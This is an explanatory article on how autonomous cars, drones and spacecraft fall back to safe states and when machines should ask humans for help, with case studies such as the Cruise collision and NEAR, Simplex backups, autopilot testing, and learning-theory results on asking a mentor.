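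Some of the systems covered by the rules rely on a person in the car to take over on request. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself into a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Other systems have no such person and must always operate without human help.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. According to the summary, the requirements set out when a car needs to reach this state, but not how to get there or which of these places to choose.

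The choice depends on how well the car can still drive and how long it will have to wait. A simple way to compare the options is

total risk = risk of getting there + risk per minute once there × minutes until help arrives

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. One unit is the risk of braking to a stop in lane.

| Where the car stops | Getting there | Each minute there | Total, 2-minute wait | Total, 20-minute wait | Total, 2-hour wait |
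|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In lane | 1 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 121 |
| On the shoulder | 5 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 7 | 17 |
| Past the next exit | 12 | 0.01 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 13.2 |

Each option is best for one of the waits. With these figures, the shoulder is better than the lane once the wait exceeds about four and a half minutes, and the exit is better than the shoulder after about 78 minutes. If a failed sensor makes all driving three times as dangerous, reaching the shoulder carries 15 units of risk and reaching the exit carries 36. The lane then remains the best choice for waits of up to about 16 minutes, and the exit becomes the best choice only after almost four hours.

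Real values would vary with traffic, visibility and the road, and many city streets have no shoulder. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, or add to a jam if many others stop at the same time, as robotaxis did in San Francisco and Wuhan. But the calculation shows that a car can't choose well without estimating its own damage and how soon help will arrive.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to their findings:

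1. The Cruise car braked hard but struck the woman, and came to a stop with her underneath.
2. Its software registered a collision but misclassified it as an impact on the car's side.
3. After a side impact, the car's programmed response was to pull over out of traffic, so it set off again.
4. It dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped for good. The dragging caused further serious injuries.

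A left-side camera had the woman's legs in view from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a scrape on the side, which is presumably why Cruise programmed it. But the car had already stopped in its lane, and it left that position for one that is normally safer. With a person under the car, moving is so risky that staying in the lane is safer however long the wait. The danger came entirely from the move to the final stop, so a safe state has to include the manoeuvre that leads to it.

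Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles when the first one happened. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, but it gives some reason to doubt that the rate was as low as one per 100 million miles.

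California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of what the company had disclosed about one of its cars dragging a pedestrian. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The UN rules on what companies must report are still unsettled. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal, addresses the duty to report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to its rationale, the text doesn't require a report if the car reaches that condition but in an unsafe place, or if it gets into conflicts on the way. The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. An injury like the one in San Francisco would presumably be reportable on other grounds, but a near miss during a pullover might not appear in the statistics, even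 though near misses are how regulators could learn about such a flaw before it hurts someone.

### Stopped cars that ran out of power

A stopped car can wait only as long as its battery lasts, because its computers, sensors and air conditioning still draw power. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, a number of Waymo cars sat in gridlock until their batteries apparently ran out, leaving them stranded in the road, some in intersections full of pedestrians. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear them. Trock relies on other news reports and social media videos, so the cause is less certain than in the Cruise case.

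If the account is right, the cars failed because of how long they were stuck. A car that draws 3 kW while standing would use 12 kWh in a four-hour jam, enough for perhaps 60 km of driving. Deciding when to recharge from the distance to the depot doesn't account for this use. The car also needs an estimate based on time, and that estimate has to be pessimistic on a night when crowds across the city leave a fireworks display at once.

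The jam also delayed the people coming to help, so the cars had to wait longer just when they were least able to. A dead car then made the jam worse. The time help takes on an ordinary day is therefore a poor basis for deciding how long a safe state must last.

Spacecraft conserve power by switching off everything they can spare. A car in a traffic jam can switch off less because it has to sense its surroundings to move with the traffic. But it could pull into a side street while it still has charge and shut down most of its systems. It would then be out of the way, with enough energy left to drive off when the road clears.

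### Hovering, landing and returning home

A drone has three common fallbacks, and none of them is best everywhere.

| Fallback | What the drone needs to reach it | How long it can stay | Who is at risk | How humans get to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Working motors and a position estimate | Minutes, until the battery runs low | People directly below, if something else fails | By radio, if the link returns |
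| Land on the spot | Control of its descent, and a local position estimate to land with precision | Indefinitely on firm, dry ground | Anyone or anything at the landing point | Somebody has to find it |
| Return home | A valid global position, a correct home point, enough energy and a clear route | Indefinitely once it has landed | People and aircraft along the route | The pilot is usually there |

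Hovering works well as a first step, but it only postpones the decision. A drone that hovers too long may not have enough energy left to fly home.

Landing on the spot depends least on stored data and works well over an empty field, but it destroys the drone over a lake and may kill someone over a motorway. Returning home brings the drone to a place that the pilot has chosen and probably cleared, but it depends most on working equipment. An opponent can also send a returning drone off course with false position signals.

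A pilot can choose a suitable fallback only after looking at the route. An inspection drone under a bridge should not respond to a lost link by climbing towards home, and a drone that crosses a river needs a different fallback over the water than over either bank. A single fallback for the whole flight is simple to check, but on many flights it will be wrong for part of the route. The better compromise is usually to plan a route on which one fallback works throughout.

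### Systems that have no safe state

Some engineers object that certain machines have no safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. A spacecraft that abandons its braking burn at a planet may fly past and lose its mission. Parker Solar Probe flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere and has to keep its heat shield facing the Sun, so it cannot wait for advice. Jones, Kubota and Smith (2024) explain that it will be out of contact during many of its solar encounters and must detect and correct pointing errors and computer glitches by itself. On this view, a designer who insists on naming a safe state for such a machine will end up calling a dangerous state safe.

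No single state is safe at all times, so designers usually provide a ranked list of states, and the machine chooses the best one it can still reach. NASA recommends several levels of fault response, with the mildest first. During a critical event such as entering orbit, NASA puts finishing the event above the safety of the spacecraft, because stopping halfway would usually be worse.

Spacecraft computers use a similar list when they restart. If an ordinary restart fails, the NASA rules call for further attempts that each rely on less of the previously saved information. The last resort is a minimal configuration that engineers have fully tested. PX4's responses to a lost position follow the same pattern, from flying home down to a plain descent. In both cases the last option depends on almost nothing else working, which is the most important property of a last resort.

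Each option added to a ranked list creates more combinations to test, and the machine must identify its situation correctly to choose among them. Cruise's car had more than one response to a collision and chose the wrong one because it had misclassified the impact. A car that stayed put after every collision would have avoided this error, but it would also have blocked traffic after minor ones. A shorter, simpler list may be safer where a wrong diagnosis could be fatal.

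The best option in a ranking may still be unacceptable, so designers also need a separate limit on how much risk they will tolerate. If no reachable state stays within that limit, they have to change where the machine operates. When the 95 kg drone at Goodwood stopped responding near a crowd, both cutting its motors and letting it fly on were dangerous. Keeping the spectators much further away would have helped more than a better order of responses.

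## How a simple backup takes control, and what testing finds

A failing machine needs a working part to steer it into its safe state. Engineers often add a second, identical computer for this. It helps when the first one burns out, but not when both run the same faulty program.

Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 in 1996, had such a spare. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the rocket's software still contained a calculation from Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, which produced a number too large for the old code to handle. The designers had assumed that every fault would come from bad hardware, so the system shut down the active unit and switched to the backup. The backup hit the same error and shut down too, and the rocket destroyed itself.

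Shared parts can be harder to spot. NASA's WIRE telescope, launched in 1999, needed both an "arm" and a "fire" signal to set off the charges that opened its cover. But a single chip controlled both signals, and it unexpectedly switched on all its outputs when it powered up. The cover opened, the coolant escaped, and the mission ended on the first orbit. Designers therefore have to trace everything a backup shares with the main system, including its power supply, sensors, code and stored data.

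### The Simplex architecture

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) proposed a backup that is deliberately much simpler than the system it protects. Engineers call this design Simplex, and aerospace engineers often use the broader term runtime assurance. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, divides it into a complex high-performance subsystem, a simple high-assurance one, and logic that checks safety and switches between them. In a vehicle, they could work together like this:

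1. The complex controller does the normal driving. It can be a huge program or a neural network that nobody is able to verify fully.
2. The simple controller runs alongside it and always has a command ready. It may only know how to brake, but engineers can test it thoroughly or prove it correct.
3. Many times a second, a monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the vehicle to safety if the complex one stayed in charge until the next check.
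4. If so, the complex controller's command goes to the brakes and steering.
5. If not, or if the complex controller sends nothing in time, the switch connects the simple controller instead.
6. The complex controller gets control back only when the vehicle is well clear of danger, or when a human releases it.

Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. For example, a fast program of unknown quality sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the original list. The final list is always correct and usually arrives quickly, even though nobody has verified the fast program.

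Sha also questioned the common belief that a system becomes more robust if it contains several differently written programs. Each extra program takes a share of a limited budget. A toy calculation shows the effect. The slides give the chance of completing a mission of length t without a failure as e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Suppose that λt equals a program's complexity C divided by the effort E spent on it, and that the total effort is 10:

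| Design | Chance that each program works | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|---|
| One program (C = 1, E = 10) | 90% | 90% |
| Three programs that vote (C = 1, E = 3.33 each) | 74% | 83% |
| Main program (C = 1, E = 9) and simple backup (C = 0.1, E = 1) | 89% and 90% | 99% |

The three programs do worse than one because each gets too little effort. The simple backup needs only a tenth of the budget to become as reliable as the single program. These figures assume that programs fail independently, and the last row also assumes a perfect monitor and switch, so the real advantage would be smaller. Still, the calculation shows why a simple backup can improve reliability more than several different programs can.

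### The recoverable set

A car can't take back a steering command the way a user can discard a badly sorted list, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before anything goes wrong, while the backup can still cope. The recoverable set contains all the states from which the backup can reach a safe state without breaking a safety limit. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away is already outside this set.

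For a car whose backup brakes in a straight line, the distance needed is

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. At 15 m/s with a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², the car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while stopping. The monitor must switch while at least 30 metres of clear road remain.

In practice the threshold should be a little longer. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks, so the threshold should be 31.5 metres. The formula also assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. If the faulty controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for that half-second, the car reaches 16.5 m/s and needs 35.1 metres in total to stop. The threshold has to allow for the worst command that the complex controller could give before the backup takes over.

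The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. The next table shows what happens if the monitor is supposed to switch at 30 metres but one of its assumptions is wrong.

| Error | Distance the car really needed | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 0 |
| Brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 35.6 m | 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) |
| Alarm comes half a second late | 37.5 m | 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) |
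| Both | 43.1 m | 10.2 m/s (37 km/h) |

If the brakes are 20% weaker than expected, the car still has 45% of its original speed when it reaches the obstacle. The backup in this example works exactly as its designers proved it would, but if their proof assumed a dry road, it doesn't apply to a wet one.

A monitor can also fail because its readings are wrong. On NASA's IMAGE satellite, radiation tripped the radio's circuit breaker. Because of a design flaw, the breaker still showed as on, so the fault-management software never reset it. With the radio off, engineers on the ground could not command a reset either.

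Designers can protect against errors by assuming weaker brakes. With an assumed deceleration of 3.5 m/s², the monitor would switch at 39.6 metres, which is enough for either the weak brakes or the late alarm in the table, but not for both together. It would also brake needlessly whenever something came within 40 metres. Driving more slowly is often better. At 10 m/s, the monitor would switch at only 19.3 metres under the same assumption.

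### Clementine and NEAR

The simplest monitor is a watchdog timer, which needs no information about the machine's surroundings. The main computer has to restart the timer regularly. If it fails to, the timer runs out and forces a reset or a safe action. This works only if the timer keeps running when the computer stops.

Clementine, a US probe, had mapped the Moon for two months and was on its way to an asteroid when its computer hit an arithmetic error on 7 May 1994. The computer had already handled some 3,000 such errors properly, according to *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011). This time it froze just after commanding a thruster to fire. Software timers should have closed the thrusters after 100 milliseconds, but they could not run on a frozen computer. The thrusters stayed open for 11 minutes and used up the fuel.

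NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) seems to describe the same accident, although its summary doesn't name the spacecraft. The project had planned an independent watchdog timer but never built it because resources were short. Engineers had also written a patch for a defective countdown timer, but left it out of a software upload.

The designers of NEAR, a NASA probe bound for the asteroid Eros, learned from this. They built timers into the thruster circuits that held a thruster open for only 20 or 40 milliseconds after each command. According to the Aerospace Corporation, NEAR's computer later crashed like Clementine's and its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the hard-wired timers cut off each firing and saved the mission.

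The official investigation found something different. Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, concluded that no computer had crashed. They reconstructed the events roughly as follows:

1. On 20 December 1998 NEAR started its main engine for a 15-minute burn. The normal jolt at ignition exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low, and the software aborted the burn within a fraction of a second.
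2. The abort script lacked a command to stop using thrusters for steering and return to the reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft without using fuel.
3. The thrusters swung NEAR towards the Sun so fast that the wheels could not stop it in time.
4. After about 38 minutes, the software began firing thrusters to remove the excess spin. When the firing ran past a five-minute limit, it switched to a spare control computer, and it made five such switches in all.
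5. The software then stopped enforcing the limit, as designed. Over the next seven hours it made eight more attempts to remove the spin, the longest lasting over 1,000 seconds.
6. NEAR eventually settled into its lowest safe mode. Controllers regained contact after 27 hours of silence, and found that 29 kg of fuel had gone.

The hard-wired timers ended every thruster pulse on time, but the software kept commanding new ones. A watchdog of this kind protects against a computer that has stopped, but NEAR's computers were still running and sending the wrong commands. A cap on total fuel use might have saved some of those 29 kg, but it could also have left the spacecraft tumbling with its solar panels pointed away from the Sun.

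The timers were still useful because they kept the thruster circuits off for the 7 to 9 seconds a control computer took to start after each switch. The ground simulator lacked this protection, and in one run it held a simulated thruster open for more than 30 seconds because of an old command.

Hoffman and colleagues ran 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, but could explain only about the first 47 minutes of the long recovery. NEAR reached Eros in February 2000, 13 months late and with almost no fuel to spare.

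### Why rarely run code keeps its bugs

The missing command in NEAR's abort script would have been easy to find. Before sending the commands for the burn, the team simulated only a burn in which everything went well. When investigators later simulated an abort, the script caused trouble every time. An earlier version of the script, prepared for a burn in July 1997, had contained the command, and nobody could establish when or why it disappeared.

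The project skipped the test because the simulator was hard to use and often gave strange results. Most of these came from the simulator itself, so staff had got used to ignoring them. The project had also returned $3.6 million of unspent money to NASA. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that spending the money on things like a better simulator might have been wiser.

Ordinary code gets tested by being used. A bug that appears in one run out of 50 will almost certainly show up in a routine that runs 1,000 times, but it has only an 18% chance of showing up in a fallback that runs ten times. The fallback's first run may also be during an emergency.

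A fallback also runs when something else has already broken, and it's hard to test every combination of faults. It can stop working even if no one has changed it. Engineers tested NEAR's emergency rules before launch, but with earlier versions of the control software than the ones running in December 1998. Hoffman and colleagues recommended repeating all the tests whenever either the rules or the control software changes. They also found the safe modes too complex, with too many branches and handovers between computers, which supports Sha's case for a simple backup.

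### What tests of drone autopilots find

Two research teams have looked for such bugs by making simulated drones fail on purpose. In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) first examined 215 bugs that users and developers had reported in PX4 and ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot. Mishandled sensor failures accounted for 20% of the bugs but 40% of those that caused a crash.

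It's impossible to test every failure at every moment. A drone with seven sensors that it reads 1,000 times a second offers about 127,000 combinations of sensors and moments each second. The team's tool, Avis, therefore concentrates on the moments when the autopilot changes mode, for example from take-off to cruising:

1. It flies a simulated mission without faults and records when the mode changes.
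2. It repeats the mission and switches off one or more sensors around one of those changes. They stay off for the rest of the flight.
3. It checks whether the drone hits something or strays much further from the normal flights than they do from each other.
4. It skips combinations that would probably repeat an earlier result, and moves on to other mode changes.

With two hours for each of two missions per autopilot, Avis found 165 unsafe situations, the best competing method found 70, and random testing found 5. The 165 cases came from ten previously unknown bugs, six in ArduPilot and four in PX4, most of which made the drone crash or fly away. Developers had reproduced two of the ten by publication. The team also put five known bugs back into the code, and Avis found them all.

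In one of the new cases, the fallback itself caused the crash. A drone was landing and less than 2 metres from the ground when its motion sensors failed. ArduPilot detected the failure correctly and started to fly the drone home, using satellite positioning to judge its height. This is accurate enough high up but not near the ground, and the drone crashed. The drone would have been fine if it had finished landing. The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight, so random testing would have needed almost ten hours for a 98% chance of finding the bug.

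In one of the old bugs, PX4 could handle a lost position or a low battery alone, but if the battery ran low after it had lost its position, its response made the drone fly away. Avis tests only sensors that stop working and report that they have failed. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings may well be more dangerous, and these results provide little evidence about that case.

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) instead varied commands and their timing. They fuzz-tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that their research group had developed over eight years. Fuzz testing means running a program with many partly random inputs. Drone Response runs on top of an autopilot such as PX4, so the two layers of software need matching records of what the drone is doing.

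| What the tests varied | Simulated flights | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| When a human pilot takes over | 3,600 | 10 |
| Commands to hold, land or return home, with disturbances such as wind | 6,480 | 56 |
| Crossing a virtual boundary, combined with pilot commands | 1,080 | 11 |

The 77 failed flights, about one in 145, fell into 11 distinct cases. Seven were real faults in how the system changed modes, and one was a fault in PX4. The other three were false alarms, because the test's rules were based on a misinterpretation of some of PX4's modes.

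One of the faults could stop a pilot from taking control of the drone early in take-off. The takeover command failed in all 20 test runs when the pilot sent it within a second of the start of take-off, and in 65% of runs when the pilot sent it between one and five seconds after the start. After five seconds it always worked. The developers hadn't known that the command worked only after the autopilot had left its initial mode.

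To see whether ordinary testing would have found the same faults, Chambers and colleagues tested a version of the software from January 2024 and looked at what the developers fixed in the following 18 months. The developers had found only one of the seven mode faults, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

The team then tried six of the faults on a real drone, and four occurred there too. In one test, the drone switched back and forth between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two faults, which involved the virtual boundary, did not occur on the real drone, so the simulator was probably wrong. The team tested only one system, which they know well, and other drones may have more or fewer such faults. But these results are strong evidence that faults in takeovers and fallbacks can remain undiscovered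 after a lot of ordinary flying.

### The cost of falling back too readily

NEAR's troubles began with an unnecessary fallback. The engine was working, and a higher limit on sideways acceleration would have let the burn continue. Engineers had seen a similar jolt during the July 1997 burn without realising what it meant for the limit.

Accepting many needless fallbacks can still make sense. Suppose a spacecraft has five years of work left, or about 1,800 days, and loses one day each time it enters safe mode. Entering is worthwhile if the chance that it saves the spacecraft is more than 1 in 1,800. But if one recovery in 500 goes wrong and destroys the spacecraft, each entry loses another 3.6 days on average, and the chance of saving the spacecraft has to be more than about 1 in 390. A milder response that loses less working time can therefore start much earlier.

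The European Space Agency (ESA) used this approach on Sentinel-1B, a radar satellite that it began lowering from orbit in 2023 after the radar lost power. In *Expect the best, plan for the worst*, Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell (2025) describe how four small thrusters wore out unevenly during the descent. In July 2023 the imbalance pushed a reaction wheel past its speed limit during a burn, and the satellite entered safe mode. The disturbance was real, but stopping the burn would have been enough.

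Recovery from safe mode typically took a full working day and at least four people, who had to send commands during radio passes of about ten minutes. Until they finished, the satellite could not manoeuvre to avoid a collision. A working satellite would also lose observations while in safe mode, and every step of a long recovery is another chance for human error.

The flight team added a rule that stopped the burn, cancelled any later burns stored on board and switched off the thrusters. The old route to safe mode remained as a backup. The first version of the rule was triggered only by wheel speed, at 250 radians per second instead of the safe-mode limit of 385. In a simulation of the July burn, it stopped the thrusters after 389 seconds and the satellite stayed out of safe mode.

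The team then simulated the complete failure of one thruster, and the new rule didn't trigger. The satellite tilted past its safe-mode limit of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) before the wheels reached the new speed limit. The engineers added a tilt limit and tried setting it to a half and a fifth of the safe-mode value. Both alarms came too late, as in the braking example, because the satellite kept turning after the burn stopped. A limit of a tenth of the safe-mode value worked, and it was still about three times the tilt in a normal burn.

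ESA uploaded the rule in September 2023. Between October and December it stopped four burns, and the satellite did not enter safe mode. Each time, one engineer handled the recovery in a single radio pass. Sintes Arroyo and colleagues say the rule prevented four safe modes, but some of these burns might have ended without trouble, since the rule acted at a tenth of the tilt that triggers safe mode. All four involved the same kind of disturbance, and the team designed the rule for only one failed thruster. Because recovery takes so little work, a few unnecessary stops hardly matter. For collision-avoidance burns, where stopping early could be dangerous, the team could switch the rule off.

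## When a machine should ask for help

A question to a human is often cheaper than a fallback, because the machine can carry on with its job once it has the answer. But it isn't free. Somebody has to read the question and think about it, and the machine may have to wait in an awkward place. It should therefore ask when

chance of error × loss from the error > cost of asking, including the delay

Suppose a warehouse robot has a 2% chance of choosing a grip that ruins a $10,000 part, and asking for help costs $5 in staff time and delay. Acting alone costs $200 on average, so the robot should ask. It should act alone only if its chance of error is below 0.05% (1 in 2,000), because the expected loss is then less than $5.

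This assumes the human always chooses the right grip. If the human is wrong 0.5% of the time, asking removes only 1.5 percentage points of risk and is worth $150, still far more than $5. Delay can matter more than human error. A robot with empty hands can wait with little harm, but a car in a live traffic lane risks a crash every minute it waits.

The robot also has to estimate its own chance of error. If it estimates 0.02% when the true chance is 2%, it expects to lose $2 and doesn't ask, which leaves it $195 worse off per decision on average. Milder overconfidence does no harm in this example, because a robot that estimates 0.1%, a twentieth of the true value, expects to lose $10 and still asks. When questions are cheap and losses are large, the rule can work even if the estimate is far off, but a neural network can easily report 99.99% confidence in a wrong answer.

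An average error rate also hides which decisions are risky. Suppose that 960 of the robot's next 1,000 decisions are easy, with a 0.02% chance of error, and the other 40 are hard, with a chance of 49.5%. The average is still 2%, but the cost now depends on when the robot asks:

| When the robot asks | Questions | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 20 | $200,000 |
| In 40 cases picked at random | 40 | 19.2 | $192,000 |
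| In half of the hard cases | 20 | 10.1 | $101,000 |
| In all of the hard cases | 40 | 0.2 | $2,100 |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |

Missing half of the hard cases costs about $99,000, whereas asking about everything costs only $2,900 more than perfect selection. With losses this large, designers should make the robot ask too often rather than too rarely, as long as enough staff are available to answer. But someone who has just approved 24 easy grips may not look closely at the 25th.

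### What can trigger a question

The simplest rule is for the machine to ask for help whenever its confidence in its best option falls below a threshold, which would be 99.95% for the warehouse robot. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that options given 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Checking calibration near the top of the scale takes a lot of data. Testers need about 6,000 cases above the robot's threshold, with no errors, to show with 95% certainty that the error rate there is below 1 in 2,000.

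Confidence is least reliable when the machine meets something new. An image classifier trained to label only cats and dogs has to divide its confidence between the two even if the picture shows a fox. Designers can also make the machine ask for help when an input is too far from anything it has handled before. Choosing a measure of distance is hard, because photographs of the same empty road at noon and at dusk differ in almost every pixel, while a thin cable across the road changes only a few.

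Repeated failure is a cruder trigger, but the machine doesn't have to judge its own confidence to use it. Suppose a software agent can do 80% of its tasks, with a 60% chance of success on each attempt, and can never do the other 20%. The chance that a task is one it can't do rises from 20% to 38% after one failure, 61% after two and 80% after three. An agent that asks after three failures would ask for help with about a quarter of its tasks, and four out of five of those requests would be for tasks it can't do. But the agent has to recognise that an attempt has failed, and the failures have to be harmless, so the trigger suits a program that can run a test and try again, but not a surgical robot.

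### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction sets a confidence threshold from past cases, so designers don't have to take the machine's confidence at face value. KnowNo, a robot planner that researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented in 2023, uses it to decide when to ask. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

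1. Developers collect 99 situations in which they know the right action.
2. For each situation, a language model lists several possible actions and gives each one a probability. The developers note the probability that it gave to the right action.
3. They want to keep the right action at least 90% of the time, so they sort the 99 numbers and use the tenth lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.12.
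4. In a new situation, the planner keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.12.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose.

If the model gives the metal bowl 0.50 and the plastic bowl 0.45, both remain options and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.03 and 0.95, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

Overconfidence is less harmful here than with an ordinary threshold. If the model often gives the right action a tiny probability, the tenth-lowest number might be 0.02 instead of 0.12. More actions then remain in each new situation, so the robot asks for help more often. Poor confidence estimates therefore take up more staff time but don't push the error rate above the target.

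The guarantee applies only to the average over many situations. The planner could keep the right action 99% of the time in kitchens and 60% of the time in workshops and still reach 90% overall. New situations have to come from the same mix as the old ones, so the method can't guarantee anything for a robot that moves from kitchens to building sites. A stricter target needs more data. The warehouse robot's 99.95% target would require at least 1,999 past cases, because with fewer the method has to keep every option and the robot asks for help every time. The method also treats all mistakes alike, although putting the metal bowl in the microwave is worse than picking up the wrong spoon.

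### Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model

KnowNo's developers set the threshold before the robot starts work. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that learns on the job and can't undo its worst mistakes. The agent works for T steps. At each step it observes an input, such as a set of sensor readings, and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The resulting action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1. This is the chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm, if none has happened so far. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product

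μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks matter because the chances of surviving each step multiply. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Standard learning theory instead adds up payoffs, and usually requires only that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. That requirement is too weak when mistakes are irreparable. For example, suppose the risk per step is 1/√T in a run of T steps. In a run of 100 steps, the risk is 10% per step, and the agent has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving. In a run of 10,000 steps, the risk is only 1% per step, but the chance of survival is practically zero.

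Plaut and colleagues therefore compare whole runs:

regret = mentor's chance of survival − agent's chance of survival

They want this total to approach zero as T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the share of steps on which it asks for help should approach zero too.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization" so that the agent can apply an answer to more than one situation. Under this assumption, if the agent faces input x but copies what the mentor would do for a similar input x′, its chance of surviving the step differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

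### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Even with that assumption, the first result is negative. For any algorithm whose share of questions approaches zero, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In other words, there are environments in which the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. The proof constructs one:

1. Divide the range of possible inputs into many equal sections.
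2. In each section, make one of two actions perfectly safe and the other slightly risky. Choose which is which independently for each section, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next.
3. Make the risk of the wrong action largest in the middle of a section and zero at its edges, which satisfies local generalization.
4. Let the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.
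5. The agent then never asks in most sections. It has to guess there, and is wrong about half the time.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, in an environment with 31,600 sections. It never asks a question in at least 97% of the sections. It makes about 484,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 126,000, so its chance of survival is 2%. With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance is about 4 in a million. Knowing all the inputs in advance would not help the agent, because it still wouldn't know which action is safe.

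This worst-case result depends on an environment that becomes more intricate the longer the agent runs, with no pattern connecting its sections. Most real jobs have more structure.

### When questions can become rare

The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class has to meet one of two conditions.

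One option is a finite VC dimension, combined with inputs that are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the policies in the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of c makes a car brake for a far obstacle but not for a near one. Inputs are not too concentrated if no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. This limit stops an opponent from choosing the exact input that would do the most damage.

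The other option is to require a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by picking every input. This requirement is stricter, but it allows the opponent to choose inputs freely. The braking rules don't meet it if distances can take any value, because an opponent can keep choosing distances close to the unknown c.

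Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues prove that this algorithm works:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. (If there are infinitely many, it uses a finite set that approximates them.)
2. On a few randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. On the other steps, it picks a policy at random, with heavier ones more likely, and looks at the action that policy proposes.
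4. It searches its stored answers for the most similar input on which the mentor chose the same action. If even that input is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
5. If the input is close enough, it carries out the action alone.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low. The distance check keeps each mistake cheap, because the agent acts alone only where local generalization limits the damage. Multiplying the number of mistakes by the cost of each gives a limit on the total. For inputs described by n numbers, and leaving out constant factors, the limits are:

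- regret: (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T
- number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ)

Here d is the dimension of the policy class and D is the largest distance between two inputs. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, σ no longer appears. The regret approaches zero as T grows. The number of questions keeps growing, but more slowly than T, so the share of steps with a question also approaches zero.

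The share of questions can approach zero extremely slowly. If the power of T were all that mattered, halving the share would take a run 64 times as long for inputs described by one number, and about 4.4 trillion times as long for inputs described by ten. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, although a good summary of it might not.

### The 2025 extension

A machine with no other task can easily avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn a reward, in environments where each action affects what happens next. They illustrate the difficulty with two unmarked actions, one leading to "Heaven", with a high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with a low reward forever. An agent without help can find out which is which only by trying one, and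 it can't go back if it picks the wrong one.

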